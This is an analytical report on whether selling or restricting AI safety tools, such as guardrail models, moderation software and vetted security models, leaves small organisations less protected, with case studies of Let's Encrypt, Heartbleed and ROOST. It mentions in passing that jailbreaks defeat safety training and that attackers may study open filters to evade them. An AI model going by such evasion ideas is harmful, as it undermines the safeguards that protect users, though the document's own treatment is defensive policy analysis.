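# Open-source and proprietary distribution of AI safety and governance tools: does restricting access leave some people less protected?

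## What safety and governance tools are, and how access to them is restricted

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) rely on additional software to keep it from doing harm. Some of this software filters what goes into an AI system and what comes out. Other programs test a system before release, keep records for regulators or search for security holes. Anyone may copy some of these tools, but others require a negotiated contract, and a few are available only to organisations that the maker has checked. Are people less safe when they are left out because a protective tool's maker sells or restricts it, and would giving it away help them?

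Many of those denied access to restricted tools think this leaves them less protected. The signatories of the International Civil Society Centre's *An Open Letter from Civil Society Leaders* fear that charities will be the least protected organisations unless they invest in AI-powered defence, as large technology companies already do. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), most governments and central banks could come to depend on American firms for their cybersecurity, because those firms decide who may use the strongest defensive models. Experts quoted in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) doubt that access matters so much. They expect AI mainly to worsen problems that companies already have, and think many can defend themselves adequately by doing the basics well.

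### The tools and their parts

A guardrail model checks the inputs or outputs of an AI system and flags or blocks harmful content. A bank might use one to block requests for help with forging payslips before they reach its customer-service chatbot. Moderation software for online communities gathers reported posts in a queue, shows a moderator the context and records the decision. ROOST, a nonprofit, offers such software free to small platforms. An evaluation framework runs a set of test questions through a model and scores the answers. A hospital could use one to measure how often a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose.

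Safety tools are software, models or datasets that people use to prevent, detect or measure harm from AI or harm done with it. They include defensive security models, which find weaknesses in software so that the owner can repair them before an attacker exploits them. One such model is Mythos, which the AI company Anthropic has offered to chosen partners under the name Project Glasswing. A governance platform, by contrast, lists an organisation's AI systems, assesses the risks of each and documents that the organisation follows the rules. A city council might use one to show an auditor which departments let AI sort benefit claims.

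Most closed models reached over the internet come with built-in content filters, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners in San Francisco. A developer who downloads an open model, however, has to choose and fit the filters from a young market in which tools duplicate one another and often do not work together. Developers also combine open and closed systems, for example by using a closed moderation service with an open model.

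A single tool can also be partly open. *Unbundling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, argues that the scale from closed to open source suits ordinary software, where openness depends mostly on access to the code, but not AI, where data, weights, code, documentation, hardware and safety mechanisms can each be open to a different degree. The intermediate arrangements it describes include publishing a full description of a method but withholding the thing itself, and granting access under a confidentiality agreement. Five parts matter most for a protective tool. The last, expert support, is not on the paper's list.

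| Part | What it is in a guardrail model | What a user cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The program that passes messages to the model and acts on the verdict | Inspect the program for faults or adapt it |
| Model weights | The numbers, learned in training, that determine the verdict | Run the filter on the user's own machines or fine-tune it |
| Data and test questions | The labelled examples behind the filter, and the items that measure its accuracy | Retrain it from scratch or repeat the maker's tests |
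| Running service | The computers that keep the filter working day and night | Use it without buying or renting hardware |
| Expert support | People who install it, tune it and answer when it fails | Get help with a fault that the staff do not understand |

An evaluation framework can have open code but secret test questions, because a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to pass them. Hosted services also differ in how open they are. A filter typically gives each item a score and flags items that score past a cut-off. A stricter cut-off catches more harm but raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that the filter wrongly flags. François and colleagues point out that some hosted services do not give developers the underlying probability scores, which makes some standard measures of accuracy impossible to compute. Customers of these services therefore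 have little means of checking how well the filter works.

### Ways of distributing a tool, and four gates

Open-source distribution means releasing a tool under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share the code. Open weights means only that anyone can download and run the trained model, whether or not the training data and code are public. A free hosted service costs nothing to use but runs on its owner's servers, so the owner can change or withdraw it. Under sales-led distribution, the maker sells the tool through negotiated contracts, often with no published price. Under vetted access, only people or organisations that the provider has checked and approved may use the tool.

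Gating is any restriction on who may obtain or use a tool, and it takes four forms.

Price is the most familiar restriction on access. *Lifting the world out of the cybersecurity poverty*, an essay in the commentator's newsletter Venture in Security, argues that most security vendors pursue the same several thousand rich buyers, and that small firms, schools and local governments cannot afford what they sell. When a vendor gives prices only by quote, buyers also spend time finding out whether they can afford the tool.

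When access requires approval, paying is not enough. Chatham House reports that OpenAI limited the release of its security model GPT-5.5-Cyber, gave the European Commission access and offered "trusted access" to defenders whose identity it had verified.

Secrecy withholds part of the tool from all outsiders, including those allowed to use the rest. Its defenders reasonably argue, and Nobel and colleagues grant, that publishing a safety system shows attackers what to dismantle, even though it also makes the system easier to scrutinise.

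Finally, usage rules apply to people who already have the tool. For example, anyone can download the weights of Meta's language model Llama 3.2, but *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) shows that its licence departs from the standard definition of open source on several counts. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta, and everyone else must comply with a list of forbidden uses.

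Llama also shows that "free" and "open" mean different things. The open-source movement used "free" as in free speech, meaning that users may do what they like with the software, whatever they paid for it. Companies can therefore charge for open-source software, and many sell support for it. Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity, is the reverse case. Google has charged nothing for it but is closing it, and its users have no right to keep it.

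For someone who depends on a filter, control over it can matter more than its price. Developers who control their own safety tools do not face unexpected updates, which François and colleagues count as a benefit of openness. Nobody can recall published weights either. This is dangerous when the model itself can do harm, but it reassures a small forum that relies on the model as a filter, although a user who keeps an old copy also keeps its faults. Open weights still require hardware, which Nobel and colleagues describe as a bottleneck that no licence can remove. They mainly have the largest models in mind, and a small guardrail model needs far less.

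### The security poverty line

Cybersecurity specialists recognised the problem of unaffordable protection well before current AI tools existed. In 2011 Wendy Nather, then a research director at the analyst firm 451 Research, coined the term "security poverty line" for the level of money, expertise, capability and influence below which an organisation cannot protect itself adequately. *Buying down risk* (Herr, Morgus and colleagues, 2022) lists schools, small firms and local governments as falling below it, as well as less obvious cases such as large companies with thin profit margins.

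The line does not correspond to a fixed budget. In an interview in *Risk Grustlers EP 20* (Joseph, 2026), Nather says nobody really knows what "enough" security costs, because the answer changes with the industry, the systems and the appetite for risk. She told Cisco, the network-equipment company where she later worked, that an organisation can spend millions and still do badly, while a smaller budget can be enough for one with modest needs.

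Money, the first of the four causes, pays for tools, staff and services. Expertise is knowing what to buy, how to configure it and how to operate it. An organisation with both may still lack capability, meaning that its circumstances stop it from acting. Nather gives the example, which Levy repeats in *The Cybersecurity Poverty Line*, of an organisation that cannot secure the network layer because it does not run its own network. Dark Reading's *How Much Security Is Enough?* includes another of her examples, an aircraft maker that has to test any new technology one aeroplane at a time.

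Influence is the power to make suppliers and partners change what they do. In her foreword to Cisco's *The Security Bottom Line*, Nather writes that some organisations leave much of their security to a third party over which they have no leverage. The document's survey suggests that larger organisations have more influence. Among those with 10,000 or more employees, 86% heard about flaws and incidents from the affected vendors or partners, compared with 60% of those with fewer than 1,000. Only about 80 people took part, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The difference in influence is starker with vetted access. The European Union said that Anthropic had offered it Mythos after talks, which a rural clinic is in no position to hold.

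Making a tool free removes the first of these obstacles but leaves the other three. Suppose a school wants a guardrail model to filter its pupils' homework chatbot, and the weights are free to download. Nobody on the staff knows how to install the filter or set its cut-off. The chatbot also runs on a supplier's servers, so the school cannot add a filter itself. The school asks the supplier to add one, but the supplier, which has thousands of other customers, declines.

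Nather says in Joseph's interview that even tools that look affordable often bring further costs, because they need extra staff, integration work or consultants before they do any good. Levy says that an organisation with money but no expertise ends up with "a shelf of unused tools". He works for Sophos, which sells managed security to such organisations, so he has an interest in that diagnosis. Herr and colleagues, who have no product to sell, reach a similar view, but add that even free expertise may not be enough, because it doesn't fix badly designed technology or weak market incentives.

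An open licence lets users change a tool's code as well as use it for free, so they do not have to persuade the maker to fix it, provided they employ somebody who can write the fix. Most of the organisations in question do not. *Cyber risk in 2026* (Moschetta and Winslow, 2026) reports that 46% of small organisations in the World Economic Forum's survey for 2026 said they had too little cybersecurity expertise, against 29% of large ones. *Closing the cyber equity gap* (Bosco, Daniel and Reitinger, 2026) reports from the same survey that 37% of non-governmental organisations, 23% of public bodies and 11% of private firms called their resilience inadequate. Of all the organisations with insufficient resilience, 85% also lacked critical skills and people, compared with 22% of the highly resilient. The organisations were assessing themselves, and a lack of skills may result from a lack of money,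 but these figures suggest that price is not the only barrier.

Poor security below the line can also harm organisations above it. Jisc, the British body that provides digital services to universities, reports from one of Nather's talks that she prefers to compare insecurity to pollution, because a well-defended organisation can suffer through a supplier it did not know it depended on. For example, attackers broke into a small heating and ventilation contractor, moved from there into the cash registers of the American retailer Target, and took the card details of millions of customers.

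### Measuring the safety gap

The safety gap is the difference in protection between those who can obtain and run a tool and those who cannot. To measure it, one has to know who obtains the tool, who runs it properly and how much harm it then stops. As a rough model, the protection that a tool gives to a group is

protection = *a* × *r* × *e*

where *a* is the share of the group that obtains the tool, *r* is the share of those who run it properly, and *e* is the fraction of the relevant harm that it stops when they do. The gap is the difference between two groups' results. The model is crude (a badly run tool counts for nothing), but it is enough to show where a free tool helps.

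In a hypothetical example, 80% of large firms buy a tool, 75% of those buyers run it well, and it stops half the harm at firms that do. The tool therefore prevents 30% of the harm large firms would otherwise suffer. Among small firms, 10% buy it and 40% of those run it well, so it prevents 2% of their harm, leaving a gap of 28 percentage points. If the maker then gives the tool away, 60% of small firms take it, and 40% of them run it well, small firms' protection rises to 12% and the gap narrows to 18 points. If the newcomers have less expertise and only 20% of all small firms with the tool run it well, protection rises only to 6%.

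Free release might also help attackers study the tool. Suppose that it then stops a quarter of the harm instead of half, while 60% of small firms have it and 40% of those run it well. Protection falls from 30% to 15% for large firms and rises from 2% to 6% for small ones, so the gap shrinks to 9 points. Because a gap can narrow partly through large firms losing protection, the level of protection in each group matters as well as the gap.

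The available data mostly concern the first factor. WAM's *Businesses increasingly adopt AI for cybersecurity* (2026) reports that 26.7% of large enterprises used AI for the security of their computer systems in 2025, against 9.6% of medium-sized and 3.7% of small ones, according to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. These figures do not isolate the effect of gating, and part of the difference arises because large enterprises are more likely to use AI at all. WAM's *AI adoption accelerates across OECD; major gaps persist among businesses and generations* (2026) reports that 52% of large enterprises used AI, compared with 20% of all enterprises with ten or more employees. It also gives the OECD's reasons for the lag among smaller firms, which include finance, infrastructure, skills and the difficulty of fitting AI into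 existing systems.

Proper use is harder to observe. A survey of purchases counts a firewall even if it lets everything through. A better starting point, which Das Chowdhury suggests in *Ought should not assume can*, is to measure security poverty by what people can do rather than by the advice they have received. The work included asking sixty senior citizens what would stop someone their age from following standard security advice. A comparable study of small organisations with free safety tools would examine whether staff can install the tools, tune them and act on alerts.

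The OECD's adoption figures describe reported use, not how much protection resulted, as Market Business News' *Large businesses are far more likely to use AI for cybersecurity* cautions. Incident records give a rough upper limit on how much harm one kind of tool could prevent. Axios reports that at least one in five cyber incidents in the telecoms company Verizon's latest annual data hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, and about a quarter of those involved a hacker exploiting a vulnerability. On that pattern, even a perfect vulnerability-finding model, available to everyone and used without error, could prevent at most about a quarter of the attacks on smaller companies. That share will rise if AI makes vulnerabilities easier to exploit, as the experts in the same article expect.

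The comparison also depends on what people would do without the tool. If a small firm can get most of the protection from sound access controls and installing updates promptly, it loses little protection when it loses access to an advanced model. Nather's reply to such advice is that if the basics were easy, organisations would already have done them. Keeping an accurate list of what one owns is hard when the systems sit in the cloud and change constantly. She may well be right, but this does not support the case for free advanced tools, because a firm that cannot keep track of its own systems will struggle to use a model that reports hundreds of flaws in them.

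## The case for free distribution and the case for selling or restricting

The simplest of the four main arguments for giving safety tools away is about cost. Once somebody has built a filter, another copy costs almost nothing and protects whoever runs it. Any price therefore shuts out people the maker could have protected at almost no cost, so the tool should be free. The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) hold a version of this view in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* and want governments to treat the means of checking AI's work as a public good.

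Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), who support open-source AI, reply in *Position* that copying a model is cheap compared with running it, which requires computers, engineers, upkeep and computing time for every use. They also doubt that volunteers and underfunded organisations can reliably keep up safety work such as adversarial testing and monitoring, and they want it publicly funded. A small guardrail model avoids most of the hardware cost, but someone still has to install and maintain it.

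Free tools might also protect people who never install them. A badly defended organisation can let an attacker through to its customers, as the heating contractor did at Target. Because it bears only part of the resulting loss, it spends too little on protection, so everyone else gains if it gets the tool for nothing. Catalini and colleagues model this for companies that deploy AI agents, meaning systems that act with little supervision. Each company bears a fraction ϑ of the harm its agents do to society, and it increases its checking until

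marginal cost of checking = ϑ × marginal harm prevented

A planner acting for everyone would set ϑ to 1. If ϑ is a quarter, the company stops checking when another hour would still prevent harm worth four times its cost.

However, an organisation that ignores harm to others has little reason to spend a week installing even a free filter. Catalini and colleagues would raise ϑ directly through strict liability, compulsory insurance and required audit trails, which work just as well with paid tools. The spillover argument is a good reason to subsidise protection, but a free licence is only one form of subsidy.

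Another argument for open tools is that outsiders can find their faults and adapt them to other languages or rules, so the tools should improve faster than their makers could manage alone. François and colleagues argue that open safety tools allow independent scrutiny, let many groups fix problems without waiting for a central authority, and give different cultures a say in what counts as harmful. They also cite the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which reports a general consensus among security specialists that open-sourcing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, who often get hold of the tools anyway. Catalini and colleagues add that users in many industries and countries will run into failures that one company's own deployments would never reveal.

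However, permission to inspect a tool doesn't mean anyone inspects it, and an open model reveals less than open code. Tan and colleagues describe published weights as a finished product without the blueprint, because researchers who lack the training data can observe what the model does but often cannot explain why. R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* notes, though, that flaws in closed systems may go undetected for longer because fewer people work with those systems.

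Finally, nobody can withdraw a published copy, so an organisation that needs continuous protection is safer with a tool it holds itself. François and colleagues value this control. Tan and colleagues describe how outside auditors lack it when they test a hosted model, because the company can revoke their access and they often cannot tell which version they are testing.

But an unmaintained copy also stops protecting its users, though more slowly. François and colleagues acknowledge that new uses and risks appear so fast that developers struggle to keep safety tools up to date. The maker of an open model can also decline to publish the next version. An open licence then gives users time to find a replacement and gives others the right to take over maintenance, though someone must be willing to do it.

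### What a sale pays for

The case for selling starts from that need for upkeep. A protective tool requires repairs, support and someone who answers for its failures. Sellers argue that sales provide a steady income for this work and donations usually do not, so users are better protected by a tool they pay for. The R Street Institute says that companies recover their research costs by selling closed systems, while open projects often have no single party responsible for security, which can slow the response to misuse.

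Another argument for selling is that an organisation without technical staff cannot use code and needs a service. For a clinic with no engineer, a filter that someone else installs and monitors may be worth far more than the right to modify it. Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to go further and sell what they call "the indemnified outcome", in which the vendor pays if its system fails.

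Their own forecast is a strong argument against the sellers' case. Only firms with enough capital to absorb large losses can offer such guarantees, so they expect a few specialised companies to supply well-checked AI and the rest of the market, probably including the clinic, to rely on best-effort automated checks. Companies can also sell labour without closing their code, as those that sell support for open-source software do. The sellers' case supports closing the code only where rivals would otherwise take the customers without sharing the cost of development, or where no donor would cover that cost.

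### When access helps the attacker

Some tools are as useful for attack as for defence. A model that finds security flaws in a hospital's software can also find them for a criminal. If wider access to a tool helps attackers more than defenders, releasing it to everyone increases total harm, so its maker should choose who gets it. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing.

Catalini and colleagues object that determined attackers already get access to strong capabilities, for instance through jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safety training. They argue that keeping models closed mostly makes independent security research more expensive. They accept that openness may make the worst outcomes worse even while it lowers the average harm. The net effect, they write, depends on how much wider access increases exploitation by attackers and how much wider scrutiny improves defence.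 They call this an empirical question but expect openness to come out ahead, because most users act in good faith.

That expectation is weaker than it looks, because the share of honest users is a poor guide to how much damage each dishonest one can do. The net effect also depends on the starting amounts of harm and prevention, not just the elasticities. Suppose attackers cause 1,000 units of harm and a tool prevents another 200. If wider access raises the harm by 2% and the amount prevented by 5%, attackers do 20 more units of harm and defenders prevent only 10 more, even though defence responded more strongly.

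Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restriction may move risk to places where nobody can see it. He cites a survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools, and an American prosecution over at least $160 million worth of smuggled AI chips. Both examples concern things that people badly wanted and could get elsewhere, whereas a small firm refused a defensive model may go without one. Gomes's middle option seems more useful for safety tools. It combines monitored access with a subsidy for those who cannot pay, which removes the price but still requires users to be approved.

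The other argument for restricting access is that some tools, such as safety tests with secret questions, stop working once people know what is in them. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't justify charging for them, because a maker can publish the testing software, keep the questions secret and score anyone's model for free. Outsiders then have to trust that the questions are good.

### An invented example

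The arguments conflict, and a hypothetical example shows how much the better choice depends on the numbers. Without protection, 100 large organisations would each suffer 50 units of harm a year, and 10,000 small ones would each suffer 1 unit. A maker can either sell a tool or release a less effective version for free. All the buyers run the paid tool properly. The free version reaches the same 90 large organisations that buy the paid tool, along with 3,000 small ones, but only 40% of those small ones run it properly.

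| | Paid tool | Free tool |
|---|---|---|
| Large organisations running it properly | 90 | 90 |
| Small organisations running it properly | 200 | 1,200 |
| Harm that the tool could act on | 4,700 units | 5,700 units |
| Share of that harm it stops | 80% | 60% |
| Harm prevented at large organisations | 3,600 units | 2,700 units |
| Harm prevented at small organisations | 160 units | 720 units |
| Total harm prevented | 3,760 units | 3,420 units |

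The paid tool prevents more harm overall, but the free one prevents four and a half times as much harm at the small organisations. Which is better depends on whether the aim is to reduce total harm or to help those with the least protection.

The free tool prevents as much total harm as the paid one when 5,700 × *e* = 3,760, where *e* is again the share of harm it stops, so *e* must be about 66%. At 60% effectiveness, the totals are equal if about 59% of the 3,000 small organisations run the tool properly instead of 40%. Spillovers would also make the totals equal if each unit of harm at a small organisation caused a further 0.61 units elsewhere and harm at large ones caused none.

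Upkeep affects *e*. Suppose the free tool starts at 70%, which prevents 3,990 units, and loses three percentage points a year because nobody pays to maintain it. After one year it prevents 3,819 units, still more than the paid tool, but after two it prevents 3,648, which is less. Any extra damage caused by attackers who study or use the free tool must also be subtracted. In the first year the free tool's lead is 230 units, about 1.5% of the 15,000 units at stake, so release does net harm if that damage exceeds 230 units.

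The maker may be able to offer both tools. If large organisations kept buying the 80% tool and small ones used the free version, the total would be 4,320 units, more than with either tool alone. This depends on large customers continuing to pay when a free version exists.

### Let's Encrypt

Web certificates are an example from older security software. A certificate confirms that an encryption key belongs to a particular domain, and browsers check it before opening an encrypted connection. Certificates used to cost between $5 and $1,000 a year, according to *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (Manousis, Ragsdale and colleagues, 2016), and getting one took manual work. In September 2015 Let's Encrypt, a project of the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), began issuing them for free and automatically. A program on the website's server proves that it controls the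 domain, for example by placing a code at an agreed address, then obtains the certificate and renews it every 90 days or sooner. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019), a paper by the project's founders, credits this automation with reducing labour and configuration errors.

Let's Encrypt's free certificates went largely to sites that previously had none. In *No domain left behind*, Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues (2016) found that 98% of the certificates issued in the first year were for domains outside the million most popular. Manousis and colleagues cite a similar count in which 90.4% of the domains using Let's Encrypt were new to the certificate system. Many of the domains' owners probably did nothing to get a certificate. Three hosting companies, Shopify, OVH and WordPress.com's owner Automattic, accounted for 47% of the domains because they switched on encryption for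 their customers.

Even so, many certificates went unused. Aertsen and colleagues tested 25,000 web addresses and found the certificate working on 63% of them. They treat this as a minimum, since some certificates protect email or internal systems, and another 11% of the addresses used a certificate from a different issuer. Manousis and colleagues put the share of domains using their certificates at 54%.

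ISRG's *10 years* (2025) reports that the share of Firefox users' connections that were encrypted rose from below 30% to around 80% in about five years. In *A Note from our Executive Director* (2025), ISRG's director, Aas, gives a higher starting point of 39% and says that Let's Encrypt, the organization's project, cannot claim all the credit. Aertsen and colleagues point to another cause, the 2013 revelations of mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, which set off a rush to encrypt. Changelog's *Let's Encrypt* reports that in 2017 the project served about 46 million websites with 11 full-time staff and a budget of $2.61 million, or less than six cents per site.

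Criminals also used certificates on phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. The security firm PhishLabs found that almost a quarter of phishing sites had encryption in the third quarter of 2017, up from under 3% a year earlier (Global Security Mag, *APWG research indicates that 25% of phishing sites are now abusing HTTPS*). By late 2020, PhishLabs put the figure at four in five. Part of the rise follows the spread of encryption across the web, and the figures don't measure how many more people the sites deceived.

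Let's Encrypt is close to a best-case precedent for AI tools. A certificate does the same job on every site and needs no tuning, whereas a guardrail model needs a suitable cut-off, uses computing power for every message and must be updated as attackers change their methods. AI filters will probably be used properly less often than certificates unless hosting companies or other suppliers install them for their customers. Let's Encrypt is also a free hosted service that ISRG could close, so its success supports the argument about cost but not the argument for tools that no owner can withdraw. ISRG depends on sponsors and worries that people will take the service for granted because they never have to think about it.

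### Heartbleed

A flaw in OpenSSL, a free code library that much of the web used for encryption, was in released versions for two years before it became public. In March 2012 OpenSSL's developers released a version with a "heartbeat" function, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL failed to check the stated length, so an attacker could send a tiny message, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, possibly including the keys that protected the site. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, estimates that 24–55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable when the flaw became public in April 2014.

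Anyone could have read the faulty code during those two years, but few people were paid to. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) reports that OpenSSL had no full-time developers and that its foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations. ACM Queue estimates that this would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time on a codebase of more than half a million lines.

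The foundation had other income, which complicates the usual claim that free tools are underfunded. Steve Marquess, who managed its money, explained in an essay carried by ZEUS News that it sold support contracts and consulting at $250 an hour. With few exceptions, customers paid for particular features, not for code review or general maintenance. About $100,000 of signed work was waiting because none of the few qualified developers had time for it. OpenSSL therefore also counts against a simple version of the argument for selling, since revenue from sales does not necessarily go toward maintenance.

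After Heartbleed, OpenSSL received money for four full-time developers and a code audit. Walden found that monthly code changes had tripled by the end of 2016. The project dealt with 91 vulnerabilities between 2014 and 2016, compared with about four a year before then, and only five of the 91 were in code written after Heartbleed. The earlier count had been low because few people were looking. Walden's data cannot separate the effect of the money from the effects of publicity, compulsory code review and hundreds of new contributors, which came at the same time.

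The fix was free to everyone, but some sites installed it much later than others. Durumeric and colleagues found that all the vulnerable sites among the 500 most popular had fixed the flaw within 48 hours, while 3% of encrypted sites in the top million were still exposed almost two months later. Warning operators directly led more of them to install the fix. The researchers notified operators of vulnerable servers in two waves, and patching was 47% higher among those they had contacted than among those they had not yet reached.

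Several other free encryption libraries, such as GnuTLS and NSS, did not have the Heartbleed flaw, so Heartbleed does not show that paid software is safer. Old flaws in open code can also still be found. The security firm AISLE used an AI system to find all twelve of the vulnerabilities that OpenSSL announced in January 2026, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026). Some dated back to 1998, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* (2026). AI makes code easier to inspect, which strengthens the case for open code when defenders look first but weakens it when attackers find the flaws before them.

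The lesson about upkeep probably applies more strongly to AI tools. A patch permanently closed the Heartbleed hole on every server that installed it, but people keep inventing new ways around a filter. The lesson about inspection applies less well, because a guardrail model's faults lie mostly in its weights and training data, where nobody can find them just by reading.

### What the cases can test

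Each argument implies something that one could observe when a maker releases, sells, restricts or withdraws a tool.

| Argument | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying costs almost nothing | Small organisations adopt a tool once it is free, and run it properly | They ignore it, or install it and leave it unused |
| One organisation's weakness harms others | Protecting small organisations reduces losses among their partners and customers | The losses stay where the attack began |
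| Outsiders can inspect and adapt | Outsiders fix faults or add languages that the maker neglected | The code is public but only the maker works on it |
| No owner can withdraw it | Users with their own copy stay protected when a hosted service closes | Their copies soon become too outdated to help |
| Revenue pays for upkeep | Paid tools perform better, and the lead grows with time | Free tools with a steady sponsor do as well |
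| Buyers without staff need a service | Small organisations get more from managed tools than from code | Most cannot afford the service, or manage without it |
| Some tools help attackers | Chosen defenders repair flaws before attackers get similar tools | Attackers get them just as soon, while other defenders wait |
| Some tools fail once known | Accuracy drops after the contents leak | The tool works as well as before |

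## ROOST: free moderation tools for small platforms

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that offers free moderation software, grew out of work at Columbia University and launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. In *Launching ROOST*, ROOST's founding president, François, puts its initial funding at $28 million. She is also the lead author of *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, so some of the arguments for open safety tools come from a person who distributes them. The founding partners include Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox, and philanthropic funders such as the Knight Foundation and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

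In 2018, Twitter bought Smyte, a company that scanned posts for abuse and spam, and cut off its customers half an hour after announcing the purchase, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer*. Discord was one of those customers and had to build its own system. Snap, Reddit and others had already built similar systems but kept them private. Smaller platforms had fewer options. When ROOST began, there were some free tools for detecting images of child sexual abuse, but ROOST found no complete system that cost little or nothing.

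ROOST supplies software but no rules, so each platform decides for itself what to forbid.

### Following one report

Suppose a member of a small gaming forum reports a private message from a day-old account. The message offers her free game credit in exchange for her password.

Osprey, which Discord built and donated to ROOST, can help show whether the message is part of a larger scam. The forum's software sends Osprey a record of each event, such as a login or a post, with details like the account's age and internet address. Osprey checks every event against rules the forum's staff have written. One rule might label any account less than a day old that sends the same link to more than 20 people. Staff can also search past events for other accounts that used the link. The social network Bluesky has a rule of about 20 lines against T-shirt spam. It labels an account as a spammer if the account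 is new, comes from a high-risk country and uses a known spam domain (Chang, *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey*).

Human moderators use Coop to decide what to do about reported messages. ROOST bought Coop's code from Cove, a commercial vendor, and has been reworking it since. The report joins a queue in Coop, which shows a moderator the message, the surrounding conversation and the sender's history. The moderator decides which rule the message broke and chooses an action, such as suspending the account. Coop records the decision and passes it to the forum's own software, which carries out the action. According to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, which announced the first full version in June 2026, Coop and Osprey still worked independently. Moderators using Coop therefore could not see what Osprey had flagged unless their platform had connected the two.

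A forum with too many reports to read can have a model assess them first. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard for this purpose in October 2025, after months of testing with ROOST. The forum gives the model a written policy and the message, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. The policy might let members trade game items but forbid them to ask for passwords. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional filter infers the rules from thousands of labelled examples, without access to the policy itself, so its owner has to retrain it when the rules change. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the forum only has to edit the policy.

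### How well the model applies a policy

The model comes in two sizes, both under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. The larger has 117 billion parameters, uses 5.1 billion at a time and runs on a single H100, an expensive data-centre chip. The smaller has 21 billion parameters, uses 3.6 billion at a time and fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to TechInformed. Good gaming computers have cards of this size.

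OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares both with Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool, and with two general models. In the hardest test, the model receives several policies at once and scores only if it judges the text correctly under all of them. The other two tests use the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that break the rules with the share of rule-breaking items that the model catches.

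| Model | Correct under every policy | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (not released) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the moderation training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

A forum that checks one policy at a time should do much better than the 46% in the first column suggests. If a test used five policies and a model judged each correctly 86% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all five right only 47% of the time.

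The smaller model does about as well as the larger one on the two F1 tests, so a forum on a small budget may lose little by choosing it. OpenAI has kept its best version for itself, but that version does much better than the released models only when it has to apply many policies at once. These are OpenAI's own tests, and someone choosing between guardrail models would learn more from comparisons of rival filters on the same data.

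OpenAI says that a conventional filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The model is also slow and needs a lot of computing power. OpenAI handles this by running small, fast filters first and sending only the relevant content to Safety Reasoner. A small forum that does the same has two systems to maintain. gpt-oss-safeguard reads only text, and its reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy. A moderator should check its explanation against the policy before quoting it to a suspended user.

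The models' moderation accuracy in different languages is also uncertain. OpenAI tested them in 14 languages, but on general-knowledge questions rather than moderation decisions. At its highest effort setting, the smaller model answered 81.9% of questions correctly in Spanish and 52.6% in Yoruba. A Yoruba-language forum would need to run its own tests before relying on it.

Someone also has to write the policy. This takes no programming, but the writer must be able to state exactly what the forum forbids. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, which ROOST helped prepare, recommends a policy of 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 words) with instructions, definitions, criteria and borderline examples. It also warns that each additional policy slightly lowers accuracy.

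### Who uses the tools, and who installs them

Osprey's best-documented user is Bluesky, which had about 39 million users in September 2025. Chang, writing for ROOST, reports that Osprey processes more than 45 million events a day there and triggers over 100,000 enforcement actions. Bluesky's safety team writes 22 rules a month, up from 13 with its earlier tools, and saves an estimated $70,000 a year on data storage. These figures don't measure how much harm Osprey stops or how often it acts against innocent users.

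Bluesky's engineers installed Osprey by connecting it to the network's stream of posts, writing functions for Bluesky's own moderation actions, and building a channel for Osprey's decisions and a receiver to carry them out. A $70,000 saving on storage helps pay for such work, but a forum with 500 members has no storage bill that large to reduce.

Discord's *How ROOST is Advancing Online Safety* describes months of engineering to separate Osprey from the company's internal systems before anyone else could use it. The article also reports that platforms using open-source safety tools have more than 360 million users. Discord presumably accounts for many of them, so the total is a poor measure of how small platforms are doing.

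Kyodo, a messaging platform whose users have sent over 150 million messages, is better evidence that a small team can benefit. Its chief executive credits Coop with catching threats to children that had gone undetected. In *Policy Without Tools Is Just Poetry*, an episode of Bluesky's podcast Off Protocol, ROOST's head of product, Juliet Shen, says Kyodo runs Coop for less than $200 a month. Kyodo's chief executive also praised ROOST's support for the team, which might be hard to provide to thousands of adopters. Another platform, unnamed but with tens of millions of users, estimates that switching to Coop cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95%.

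Coop's other listed users are weaker evidence that it has widened access to moderation tools. ROOST names Notion and Musubi alongside Kyodo, but Notion was already a customer of Cove, and Musubi sells moderation services, including a managed version of Coop.
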